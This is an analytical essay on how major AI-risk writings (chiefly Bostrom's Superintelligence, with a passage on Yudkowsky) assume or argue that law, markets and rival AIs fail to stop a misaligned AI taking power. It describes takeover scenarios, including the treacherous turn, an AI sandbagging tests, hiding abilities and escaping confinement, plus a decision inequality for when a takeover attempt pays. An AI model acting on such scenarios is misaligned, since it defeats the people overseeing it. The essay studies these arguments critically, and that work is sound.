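# How the main AI risk texts argue or assume that law, markets and rival AIs fail to stop a misaligned AI

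## What an external check is and where the argument needs it to fail

For about two decades, a number of philosophers and AI researchers have argued that an advanced AI system could take power from humanity and keep it. Their concern is misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues objectives its developers and users did not intend. Most of the debate has been about the system itself, such as what goals its training would produce and whether it would hide them. But governments, courts, customers, insurers and other AI systems could all obstruct a takeover, so an argument that ends in catastrophe also needs the premise that they would not obstruct it enough to prevent it.

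An external check is anything outside the AI's goals and design that can prevent, detect, limit or reverse its taking of power. The most important are law, markets and rival AIs.

Four authors have done much to shape the argument. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out its premises about goals and power in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and built on them in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the most pessimistic version in *AGI Ruin* (2022) and, with Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover* (2022),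 by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of his there, describes how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI that seizes control. Critics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reply that this literature treats capability as if it were already power.

### The bare argument and its missing premise

Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI can have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is.
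2. Power is useful for reaching most goals.
3. So a misaligned AI has a reason to seek power.
4. So it takes power.
5. So catastrophe follows.

The opening claim, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence can serve any goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, so a very intelligent system could devote itself to computing decimals of pi. The thesis concerns what is possible, not how likely a laboratory is to build such a system. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, therefore adds the premise that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they deploy an agent, that they have trained out its unwanted tendencies.

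The claim about power is called instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems will show "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom argued that an agent usually has reason to survive, keep its goals intact, think better, improve its technology and gain resources, because these help it achieve whatever goals it has. Together these things are usually called power, which Carlsmith suggests thinking of as the number of options an agent has.

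Even if all of that is true, it does not follow that the AI takes power. Suppose a misaligned AI runs a warehouse, and its real objective is to move as many parcels as possible. It has a reason to want every warehouse in the country. But the bank refuses it an account, the owner reads its logs, and a competitor's system reports its attempt to buy lorries under a false name, so it never gets a second warehouse. The argument therefore needs one more premise, that external checks do not stop the AI in time, even all of them together.

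Some of these texts explicitly separate seeking power from getting and keeping it. Carlsmith calls the step from one to the other "non-trivial", at least on a large scale. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini for the journal Philosophy Compass, treats the reasons for thinking that AI systems might seek power separately from the reasons for thinking that they might obtain it. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) lists permanent human disempowerment as a separate step, but she mainly weighs the evidence for misalignment and power-seeking and says little about that last step. Tarsney includes success in gaining power among the further things one might have to believe. He also points out that catastrophe could come from the loss of human control itself, from what the AI does with its power afterwards, or from the means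 it uses to gain power, such as killing people who could threaten it.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to an earlier step in the argument, which is easy to confuse with the claim that external checks fail. He argues that "power would help an agent reach its goals" does not imply "the agent will pursue power", still less that it will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. His example assumes the police would not stop him, so the restraint comes from his own scruples. External checks matter when an agent lacks such scruples. Even Thorstad's strongest formulation of what the argument must show, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, concerns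 a degree of pursuit that would be catastrophic *if successful*. Proving it in full would still not show that law, markets and rival AIs would fail to stop the agent.

The two gaps are not quite independent, because how much power an agent has reason to seek depends on how much opposition it faces. Tarsney's formal treatment shows this. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). On several precise versions of this idea, an agent with randomly drawn preferences is more likely to choose the more powerful of two positions. Many pairs of positions, however, have no ranking, because which one gives more power depends on the agent's preferences. In a version of his proof with four possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out a single outcome and draw evenly from the other three. Another lets it raise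 the probability of a single outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with all the others should rule it out, because that guarantees a good result, while the other option gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome should raise its probability, because that gives a 1/2 chance of getting it instead of 1/3.

The difficulty largely disappears when near-absolute power is attainable, because almost every agent would want the ability to bring about nearly any outcome. In a multipolar world, where several actors have comparable strength and seeking more power is very risky, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may tell us relatively little about how AI agents will behave. So the prediction that an AI will seek world power is strongest where the checks are already weak. An author who bases that prediction on the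 prospect of near-absolute power has already relied on the missing premise, that external checks fail, before discussing the takeover itself.

### How each check works

Checks work in a few ways. A *threat* attaches a penalty to an act but leaves the choice to the agent. *Exclusion* withholds something the agent needs, such as a bank account, a licence or computing hardware. *Resistance* is opposing an attempt already under way. *Detection* is noticing the attempt, and the other three mostly depend on it.

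Law consists of enforced rules: regulation, liability, property, contract, criminal law and treaties. Its best-known means is threat. Bostrom notes in a footnote that filing a tax return may be a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in present-day societies, since it averts trouble that would keep them from their other goals. So where enforcement works, almost every agent has an instrumental reason to obey the law, just as it has one to seek power. Law also works by exclusion, when a regulator withholds a permit, and by resistance, when police seize a server. But it doesn't stop what it permits. In the comments under Carlsmith's later post *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, one critic who had argued against violent or unlawful takeovers conceded that the objection did not apply to a lawful and peaceful one, in which people voluntarily hand control to AIs over time.

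Markets, as a check, are the pressure that customers, investors, insurers and competitors put on what firms build and deploy. They can restrain a firm by refusing to deal with it, as when a customer does not buy, an insurer does not cover, or a cloud company does not rent out its servers. But market pressure can favour haste as easily as safety. Carlsmith gives competition between developers as a reason to expect risky deployment, but he also notes that pharmaceutical firms compete and gain from being first without an evident race to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have together raised the minimum standard.

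A rival AI is another AI system of comparable capability, aligned or misaligned, that could oppose the AI in question or join it. It can act as a check by detecting an intrusion, defending a network, or getting to the resources first. Bostrom allows for this last case when he writes that an agent that starts late may find its competitors have left it nothing to colonise. He also admits that "we do not currently fully comprehend" how superintelligent agents would reason if they were unsure whether they had powerful peers.

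Carlsmith's distinction between controlling an agent's *options* and controlling its *incentives* applies to all three. He imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. He limits Bob's options by not giving him access to the company's bank account. Paying Bob for the work shapes his incentives, as do social and legal pressures, which reduce his reasons to steal even if he could. The arrangement is safe without Bob being good, but it depends on his abilities. If Bob hacks well, he may reach the account anyway, and if he is hard to catch, he has less to fear from the law. Any check of this kind has to get stronger as the agent becomes more capable, and the disagreement between the risk authors and their critics is largely about whether it can.

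### Checks on developers and checks on the AI

The same institution can act both on the people who decide whether to build and deploy a system, before its release, and on the system itself afterwards.

| Check | On developers, before release | On the AI, after release |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Safety rules, licences, the prospect of liability | Investigation, seizure of assets and hardware, forced shutdown |
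| Markets | Buyers, insurers and investors shun unsafe products, or reward speed | Banks, cloud companies and suppliers refuse to deal with it |
| Rival AIs | Other systems expose hidden objectives in testing; competing products push a firm to hurry | Other systems detect it, defend against it, compete with it or join it |

Courts award damages after the harm, but the prospect of damages influences developers beforehand because the people involved have property and reputations to lose. Whether anything similar would influence the AI is a separate question. Carlsmith also expects that some systems might be deployed unintentionally, in which case the checks on developers fail without anyone having weighed the consequences of release.

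An author can trust one kind of check and distrust the other. Someone might think that a determined government could stop companies from building a dangerous system, but that nobody could stop the system once it was running. Someone else might expect companies to neglect safety, but trust well-defended networks and other AIs to stop any system that escapes. Both could write "regulation will fail" or "regulation could work" and mean opposite things about where the danger lies. Readers therefore need to know whether a claim about law is about restraining the companies or the AI.

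### When an attempt at takeover pays

A simple inequality helps to locate what each check does to the AI's choice. It is an illustration only: none of the four authors' arguments rests on it in this form, and the numbers are invented. Let q be the AI's chance of success if it attempts a takeover, S what it gains from success, C what failure costs it, and T the value to it of carrying on lawfully. The attempt pays only if

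q·S − (1 − q)·C > T,

which is the same as q > (T + C) / (S + C).

Suppose success is worth S = 100 to the AI, the penalty for failure is C = 50, and lawful life is worth T = 10. The threshold is then 60/150, so the attempt is worth making if its chance of success exceeds 0.4. Improving lawful life to T = 40 raises the threshold to 90/150, or 0.6. Keeping T at 10 and raising the penalty to C = 200 puts it at 0.7. But if the prize is very large, at S = 1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.09 even with T = 40 and C = 50.

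The idea is older than most of the texts discussed here. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, treats an AI's decision to attack as a comparison between the expected utility of cooperating and that of an attack that might fail. He considers an AI that might defeat humanity less of a threat than one that certainly could, because it would be less likely to win and have less reason to try. In the notation above, q affects both the AI's decision and the outcome if it attacks. Shulman also suggested building systems whose demands for resources people could easily satisfy. If an AI can lawfully get everything it would get by conquest, S equals T, the threshold is 1, and the AI has nothing to gain from an attempt.

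Law can act on three of the four terms. Punishment raises C, enforcement lowers q, and property and contract raise T by giving the AI something worth keeping, provided the law recognises its holdings or someone credibly promises to honour them. Markets raise T when they pay for lawful service and lower q when suppliers refuse to deal. Rival AIs mainly lower q, and they lower S if the winner would have to share its gains or keep fighting for them, but they raise q if they become allies. Detection lowers q and is necessary for imposing C. An AI that expects its owners to retrain or delete it next month anyway has a low T and little to lose by failing, so threats do little to deter it. Checks on developers mostly fall outside the inequality because they affect whether anyone releases such an AI, but they can also lower q by limiting the access it starts with.

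The condition also shows why an AI's good behaviour under a check proves little about how it would behave without one. Bostrom warns that an AI computing pi might cooperate for as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying the human species, it would change course at once, without any change in its goals.

This model is crude because it has one AI making one all-or-nothing bid, and it leaves out smaller thefts of power that might never provoke a response. If law, markets and rival AIs each failed half the time, all three would fail together one time in eight if their failures were independent, but half the time if a single cause, such as an enormous lead in capability, defeated them all at once. The number of attempts also matters. If a hundred systems each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded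 would be about 63 per cent. Anyone who argues that the checks fail therefore has to say whether they fail separately or together, and against how many attempts.

### Argued, stipulated, implicit

A text can treat the failure of a check in three ways, and the labels are easiest to grasp from invented cases.

The failure is *argued* when a text gives a reason for it, for example: "The police could not have stopped the system, because it ran as thousands of copies in forty countries and no court had jurisdiction over more than a few." The label applies even if the reason is poor, because a critic can still dispute that reason.

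An author *stipulates* the absence of a check by stating it as an assumption, for example, "Suppose, for what follows, that no government intervenes." The text can then show what would happen if governments stayed out, but not that they would stay out. Quoting its conclusion without the assumption therefore changes the claim.

The assumption that an external check fails is *implicit* when the conclusion depends on it but the author does not mention it, as in "The system had more use for hardware than its owners would allow, so by spring it controlled every data centre on the continent." This sentence leaves out why the owners, their lawyers, the electricity company and everyone else's computers did not stop the system.

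One text can get different labels for different checks, or for the same check at different points. For example, an author may argue at length that competition will push companies to release unsafe systems but say nothing about whether banks would deal with the AI afterwards.

A text's silence about a check needs the most careful reading, because it has at least three possible causes. The author may have overlooked the check, and considering it would change the conclusion. The author may have left it out for simplicity, in which case they often discuss it elsewhere or would readily add it. Or an earlier premise may have made the check irrelevant. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an early statement of the worry, illustrates the last possibility. It moves from AI designs that look safe at first to human extinction once their development reaches a "Singularity",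 and it argues that the intelligence explosion behind this, in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI, may be sudden. Courts and insurers need time to act, so a reader who accepts a sudden enough jump will not expect the paper to discuss them. But if the reader doubts the jump, law, markets and rival AIs all become relevant again, and the paper has no argument against any of them.

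## Bostrom: a lead too large for rivals or states to answer

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, traces the failure of most external checks to one cause, the size of the first project's lead. By superintelligence he means an intellect that far surpasses human minds in almost every domain. His argument about power runs roughly like this:

1. Once an AI reaches human level, its intelligence is likely to rise quickly.
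2. If it does, the first project to get there will probably end up far ahead of the others.
3. A big enough lead is a *decisive strategic advantage*, his term for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.
4. A superintelligence with this advantage would probably use it to form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level.
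5. Its goals would then determine what becomes of humanity.

Bostrom allows that a singleton could be a democracy, or even a strong set of global norms with effective enforcement, as well as an AI or a tyrant, provided it could solve all major global coordination problems. The danger is a singleton whose goals no human would have chosen.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom assumed that the agent had no rivals, and only in the book two years later did he try to show why it would have none. The paper makes the limited claim that an agent in a position to become the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, and it treats this as a special case. When Bostrom described an agent perfecting its technology and spreading through space, he stipulated that it had no significant rivals. He expected agents with peers to behave differently. They might find that acquiring more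 resources was not worth it, and an agent that needed others to trust it might even adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them verify the change.

### Why the rise might be quick

Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. A fast one takes hours, days or weeks, a slow one takes many years or decades, and a moderate one falls in between. He expresses its speed as a ratio:

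rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so the same effort makes a system with low recalcitrance much smarter. Bostrom says the expression is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms.

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. If a single missing insight has held the AI back, finding it could take the system from well below human level to well above. Working software can run on more computers, or faster ones. An AI that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read at a computer's speed, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Optimisation power also tends to grow, because promising results attract money and researchers, and eventually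 the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. Bostrom calls this point the crossover.

In one of his illustrations, outside effort alone doubles the system's capability every 18 months. From the crossover on, the system adds its own capability to that effort. With I for intelligence and c for the constant outside effort,

dI/dt = (c + I)·I.

The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. The equation gives infinite capability at 18 months, though Bostrom notes that growth would reach physical limits before then.

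Thorstad disputes this premise in another paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, that one slow component can hold up all the rest, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. In Bostrom's terms, he is arguing that recalcitrance rises. If it rises in proportion to intelligence while the system does all the work of improving itself, optimization power and recalcitrance grow at the same rate, so intelligence grows linearly and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

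Bostrom anticipated part of this, pointing out that a takeoff can be fast even if recalcitrance rises moderately, as long as optimisation power grows quickly enough. But he concedes that nobody has a good picture of how steeply recalcitrance rises in the region that matters. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but he doesn't rule out a slow one. This is a fairly modest conclusion, given how much the later steps of his argument depend on it.

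In this part of the book, Bostrom treats law as one influence on recalcitrance. He suggests that regulations might limit the copying of emulations (software minds copied from scanned human brains) or give them a minimum wage, which would slow progress. He finds it equally possible that such restraint would give way once competition intensified.

### What a six-month lead is worth

The faster projects are improving, the further ahead a lead of a few months puts the leader. If two projects follow the same path L months apart, and capability doubles every D months, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower.

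| Doubling time | Multiple with a one-month lead | Multiple with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 4 |
| Two weeks | 4 | 4,096 |

These numbers are only an illustration, since there is no agreed measure by which one AI is four times as capable as another. But a half-year lead that means little when capability doubles every year could be overwhelming when it doubles every two weeks.

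The gap in capability can widen even if the lead in time stays the same. If two projects followed Bostrom's equation six months apart, the leader would be about 1.3 times as capable as the follower when the leader reached crossover, 2.3 times as capable a year after that, and nearly 70 times as capable 17.9 months after crossover. With linear growth, which rising recalcitrance might produce, the ratio would shrink towards one.

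Bostrom makes the same point with a moderate takeoff lasting a year. The leading project's AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. A competitor begins its takeoff six months after the leader. When the leader reaches strong superintelligence, the competitor is still three months short of its own crossover, even though the two takeoffs overlap. Bostrom thinks the leader could use those three months to disable the competing project and make its own position permanent.

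This assumes that the follower learns nothing useful from the leader. Bostrom recognises that ideas spread, especially where intellectual property is weakly protected, and that a leader might also face expropriation, taxation or a break-up under anti-monopoly law. He compares the follower to a racing cyclist, who benefits from riding close behind the leader but loses the shelter if he drops too far back. A leader might also prevent leaks or sabotage its competitors, and an AI has no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe. These are reasonable answers to the worry about imitation but much weaker answers to the one about expropriation and antitrust, because a government can seize or split up a company however advanced its technology is, at least until the company or its AI can resist.

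Bostrom estimates how long leads last from six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the fission bomb, satellite launchers and intercontinental missiles. The leads were about 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months, all longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. He infers that two projects would almost certainly not go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several probably would in a slow one, and that either outcome is possible in a moderate one. These few cases are some evidence of how long leads last, but none of the technologies could improve itself, so they show very little about how much an AI developer could do with a lead.

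#### The crowded race

The main alternative picture looks more like the Industrial Revolution. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarises it as continuous growth that spreads among many projects through trade and the theft of technology. In this picture, the others are always only slightly less powerful than the leader, and they form coalitions to offset its advantage. The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar argument against Yudkowsky years before.

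People who hold this view often cite Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He argues that an AI slightly too weak to transform the world would already be very valuable, so many people would have invested heavily by the time a stronger one arrived. The first superintelligence would then face systems nearly as good as itself.

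This objection challenges the step from a quick rise to a decisive lead, but "slow" is relative. An economy that doubles in a year would be growing faster than any in history, and shorter doubling times make an ordinary lead more valuable. Kokotajlo concludes that one project could still gain a decisive lead.

AI Impacts' *The “surely not faster than the rest of the world combined” argument* discusses another objection, that a single project would need more power to innovate than everyone else put together. A superintelligence that appeared in today's world might have that much, but in reality the rest of the world would be going through an intelligence explosion too. If ten equally capable followers could simply add their capabilities together, a leader six months ahead would outweigh them only if capability doubled in less than about 1.8 months. Against a hundred followers, the doubling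 time would have to be less than about 0.9 months. Real rivals would combine their capabilities less effectively, because they keep secrets from one another and the leader could try to disable them one at a time. Still, comparing the leader only with the second-placed project leaves out most of the opposition.

So far, AI development has looked more like the crowded race. Several companies have held the lead since 2023, and competitors have usually caught up within months. This is evidence against the view that one project would be years ahead of the field, but it is weaker evidence against Bostrom, whose example needs a lead of only six months and has most of the gap open up after the crossover. The evidence against him would be stronger if rivals stayed close together while AI systems did most of the work of improving their successors.

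### Whether states would step in first

Bostrom expects that if respected scientists came to believe superintelligence was close, intelligence agencies would start watching the relevant groups, and governments would try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed near takeoff. A powerful state might also get hold of a foreign project by theft, bribery, threats or conquest, or destroy it. He thinks officials could fairly easily identify most of the capable researchers from their papers, conference talks and degrees.

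He then gives reasons why this might not work. A secret project could hide behind ordinary software development. An AI breakthrough might come without gradual advances to warn anyone. Officials might avoid the subject because it is associated with hype, or industry might lobby to play down the danger. Even good information may not reach the right person. Leo Szilard had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign the letter that alerted Roosevelt to the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt stayed sceptical even after the Manhattan Project reached full scale.

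All this supports only Bostrom's conclusion that a total intelligence failure "cannot be ruled out". One of his reasons is also out of date. He wrote in 2014 that AI research needed only a personal computer, but the leading systems now need large data centres, which are much harder to hide.

However, a state that notices a project in time may not make anyone safer. If it nationalises the project, it may be in just as much of a hurry as the previous owner. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. A government that followed this advice would join the race. If it built a misaligned AI, some of the rivals that might have opposed the system would be gone, because the government would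 already have used its monitoring to stop them.

Treaties could slow the race, but Bostrom thinks distrust would make them difficult. He recalls the Reykjavik summit of 1986, where Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev didn't believe him, since the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows. Bostrom suggests that stronger global institutions and effective monitoring would make agreement easier. He is firmest that a fast takeoff would leave almost no time for news to spread or for anyone to react, so a government would have to act before the takeoff began.

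### From a capability lead to power over states

None of this yet shows that a project with a large lead could overpower a government. A system that is 4,096 times better at designing software is not obviously 4,096 times better at winning a war. Bostrom recognizes this problem and writes that if we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

Bostrom lists six tasks that matter for gaining power and asks what an AI could do if it excelled at each. These "superpowers" are improving its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system with one of them might use it to get the rest. An AI that was good only at strategy, for example, might arrange for human programmers to make it more intelligent.

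He then describes a takeover in four phases. Researchers first build an AI that can improve itself with their help. It then becomes better than they are at AI design, and its capability rises rapidly. Next it prepares in secret, hiding its abilities while it escapes confinement, earns or steals money, and pays or persuades people to work for it. When it no longer needs secrecy, it either attacks humanity with weapons it has developed or builds so much infrastructure that humans can't survive. Bostrom warns readers not to focus too much on the details, because a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any he can think of.

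The warning is fair, but it makes the argument difficult to test. If a critic points out that a bank would freeze the AI's account, Bostrom can reply that the AI would have foreseen this, because he specifies that it doesn't adopt a plan so stupid that present-day humans can see why it would fail. In one of his examples, borrowed from Yudkowsky, the AI orders biological materials from commercial laboratories, and Bostrom doesn't discuss whether the laboratories would screen the order. He acknowledges that better cybersecurity might slow the AI down, but he doubts that such developments would matter in the end, since a superintelligence's power lies "in its brain, not its hands" and one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough.

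Bostrom's definition of a superpower creates another difficulty. An AI has the hacking superpower only if it is much better than the people defending the computers. For technology research, economic productivity and self-improvement, he sets a higher bar: the AI's ability must substantially exceed that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. An AI with all six superpowers could very plausibly defeat any government, but only because it outclasses its opponents by definition. Bostrom therefore needs to support the claim that the first superintelligence would have all six.

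Bostrom supports this claim mainly with comparisons. Humans dominate the planet because of a small mental advantage over other animals, and he suggests that a superintelligence might exceed us by as much as we exceed a beetle or a worm. If the gap were that large, few people would expect courts or armies to stop the AI. The comparison is much weaker evidence about an AI that is several times better than human experts at some tasks and faces thousands of those experts, who have their own AI tools and control the electricity. Bostrom also assumes at the start of the takeover scenario that the AI has no peers, so his case for the absence of rival AIs rests on his earlier chapter about leads.

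More recent writing often takes a similar step. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to develop superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and stop others from building their own superintelligence. The author calls this speculative but plausible, given how rapid technological progress could become. Like Bostrom's account of superpowers, this scenario describes what a large enough advantage would allow but doesn't specify how large an advantage each feat would require.

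### Why the leader would use its advantage

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. Bostrom discusses this case because it suggests an actor may have a decisive advantage, or something close to it, and not use it. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology, and Stalin rejected it.

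Bostrom thinks that several things restrain people who hold such a lead and might not restrain an AI. People value additional resources less as they gain more, so a state won't usually risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. They often follow rules or play a social role instead of maximising anything. They are also unsure how a seizure of power would turn out, and conquest is expensive and kills many people.

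They also have to trust their fellow conspirators. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty might then exclude the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Each of the original hundred therefore has some reason to uphold the existing rules. An AI that is a single unified agent doesn't have this problem. It might also value every extra unit of resources as much as the last, see the consequences more clearly, and be able to disarm other countries easily.

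The argument works against the assumption that an AI would behave like Truman's government, but not every AI would differ from it in these ways. A system made of many copies with different goals might still have the conspirators' problem. America's four-year lead in an extremely powerful weapon was also not enough to make world domination easy. Bostrom's example of disarming all other nations at the press of a button suggests that a decisive strategic advantage would have to be far larger.

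### The advantage as a premise for doom

In his eighth chapter, Bostrom asks whether doom is the default outcome. He starts from his earlier claim that the first superintelligence might well get a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it shape the future as it liked. He combines this with the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence to conclude that humanity could easily become extinct, because human beings are a resource and a possible threat.

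Bostrom's wording is more cautious than many summaries of the book. He writes of "a plausible default outcome", says that the first superintelligence *may* shape the future, and acknowledges loose ends, including whether a project could prevent its AI from getting the decisive advantage. He also recognizes that readers may find it hard to believe that society wouldn't shut the project down in time. His immediate answer is the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to form a singleton.

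Such an AI and a good one both behave well because they want to be let out of the laboratory. In the previous section's inequality, the misaligned AI waits until its chance of success, q, is high enough. Testing therefore fails to detect misalignment just when detection matters most. Bostrom adds that an AI might deliberately do badly on tests of its intelligence, or malfunction in a reassuring way so that engineers put more trust in its successor.

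He also tells a story about how markets could make this worse. Over several decades, companies put AI into cars, trains, household robots and weapons. There are accidents, some people call for regulation, and the systems improve. The systems become safer as they get smarter, and people come to expect this. By the time a laboratory tests a much more general system, the industry is large and politically important, earlier warnings have looked foolish, and the test results are excellent. Customers and investors press ahead because of real evidence about weaker systems.

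This is one of the book's stronger passages on external checks. It explains how a dangerous product could still win approval in a functioning market with honest safety data. But the argument works mainly against checks that rely on watching how the AI behaves. A rule that no AI may control a power station without a human operator, for example, could hold whatever the test results were, unless industry pressure got it repealed. The treacherous turn also requires the AI to become strong enough to strike. If several systems of similar strength keep watch on one another, a misaligned AI might behave well for a very long time without ever reaching that point.

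### When power is balanced

Bostrom considers the hope that society would constrain a superintelligence when he discusses *incentive methods*, which give an AI reasons to behave well whatever it ultimately wants. He compares the AI to a rich charitable foundation. Even if the founder fails to control its aims, the foundation obeys the law to avoid fines and closure, and treats its employees decently because it needs them.

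Bostrom answers that this "presupposes a balance of power", since neither legal nor economic sanctions can restrain an agent with a decisive strategic advantage. That is nearly all he says about why law would fail against the AI itself. The argument is valid, and it is short because it relies entirely on the earlier chapters. It doesn't apply if the AI lacks that advantage.

The project that built the AI could also supply the incentives. Bostrom imagines an AI that values secret codes, which its operators hand over one at a time as long as it cooperates. The first code gives it 99 per cent of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives it 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. If rebelling carried at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next code, and cooperating less than 1 per cent, the AI would always cooperate, since all the later codes together are worth so little by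 comparison. In the earlier notation, lawful life, T, is worth almost as much as success, S. But the AI has to trust its operators to keep handing over codes, and they have to be able to tell whether its work is in their interest. It might decide that seizing the codes was safer. The method is also only partly an external check, because the developers must first have given the AI this unusual goal.

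Bostrom accepts that if several AIs emerge with comparable power, the balance between them might prevent any one from taking over the world. But he thinks that unless takeoff is slow by default, someone may have to synchronise the projects deliberately to create that balance. The balance also wouldn't make the AIs' goals good. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would still use its share of the world's resources to make them, which he regards as a wasted opportunity but not a threat to the species.

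In his chapter on multipolar outcomes, Bostrom notes that horses lost their jobs when machines became cheaper, and that human workers might too. Unlike horses, people own capital, and in a rapidly growing economy they could live well on its returns even if wages collapsed. This works only while something protects their property from agents far more capable than they are. Bostrom also argues that rival AIs could check one another for a while, but a singleton might still form later through a second technological transition, groups of closely cooperating copied minds, or a treaty.

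Bostrom has since taken more interest in what ordinary institutions could do. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) sets out a model in which one or more companies develop AGI within a government-defined framework, with shareholders from many countries, stronger corporate governance and less risk of expropriation. In a preamble to a later version, he calls this "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo approximates. Without claiming much conviction, he offers it as an option to compare with others, such as a new Manhattan Project or an international organisation. Part of its appeal is that people have much more experience with property rights than with newly invented forms of global governance.

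The proposal is compatible with *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom never denied that law could govern companies. But in 2014 he listed expropriation among the things that could hold a frontrunner back, and in 2025 he wants to reduce the risk of it. Investors around the world need some protection from expropriation for their shares to be worth anything. The same protection makes it harder to stop a leading company from pulling further ahead, unless the government keeps other powers to intervene.

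### Bostrom's treatment of the three checks

Bostrom argues that rival AIs would fail as a check because of the speed of takeoff and the way a modest lead can grow after the crossover. Critics can dispute both reasons. The takeover scenario is the only place where he stipulates that the AI has no peers.

Bostrom also argues that law fails, but for different reasons at different stages. Before release, states might not notice the danger, or might notice it and join the race. He leaves open how likely this is. After release, sanctions fail because the AI has a decisive strategic advantage. The book doesn't test law independently at this second stage, since law fails there if rivals have already failed to stop the AI.

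Bostrom's argument about markets covers only the period before the AI's release, when commercial success and good test results encourage everyone to continue. After release, the AI earns money and buys computers, services and influence, and Bostrom says almost nothing about whether banks, cloud companies or suppliers might refuse to deal with it. He implicitly assumes that they would fail to stop it, though their refusal would probably be irrelevant if the AI's lead were large enough.

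Bostrom therefore does argue for the step from capability to power, contrary to the charge that he doesn't. But his argument depends very heavily on the lead, and its weakest part is the estimate of how much power a given lead would give. If takeoff were slow and several AIs stayed close in capability, he gives little reason to think that law must fail, and he says himself that the balance between them might prevent a takeover.

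## Yudkowsky: superior capability and agreements among AIs, with the objection from law

Bostrom allowed that several AIs of similar strength might keep any one of them from taking over. Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't expect that to protect humans, for two separate reasons that readers often confuse. First, he argues that a mind far better than its opponents at planning and invention will beat them by means they didn't think of, so he doesn't need to show how courts, banks and armies would each fail. Second, he grants that there may be many powerful AIs with different goals, but expects them to reach agreements with one another that leave humans out.

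### Winning by means nobody foresaw

Yudkowsky already makes the argument from capability in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. He describes three ways people imagine a very intelligent AI, and calls all three unreliable. Some picture a gifted human being, who files patents, makes money on the stock market or leads a political faction. Some picture a future civilisation with technology we lack. Others think of the gap between species, where one side can't follow what the other is doing. Which picture people choose still affects how they think about checks such as law and markets, because anyone who pictures a gifted human filing patents and trading shares has already assumed that the AI works inside institutions with rules.

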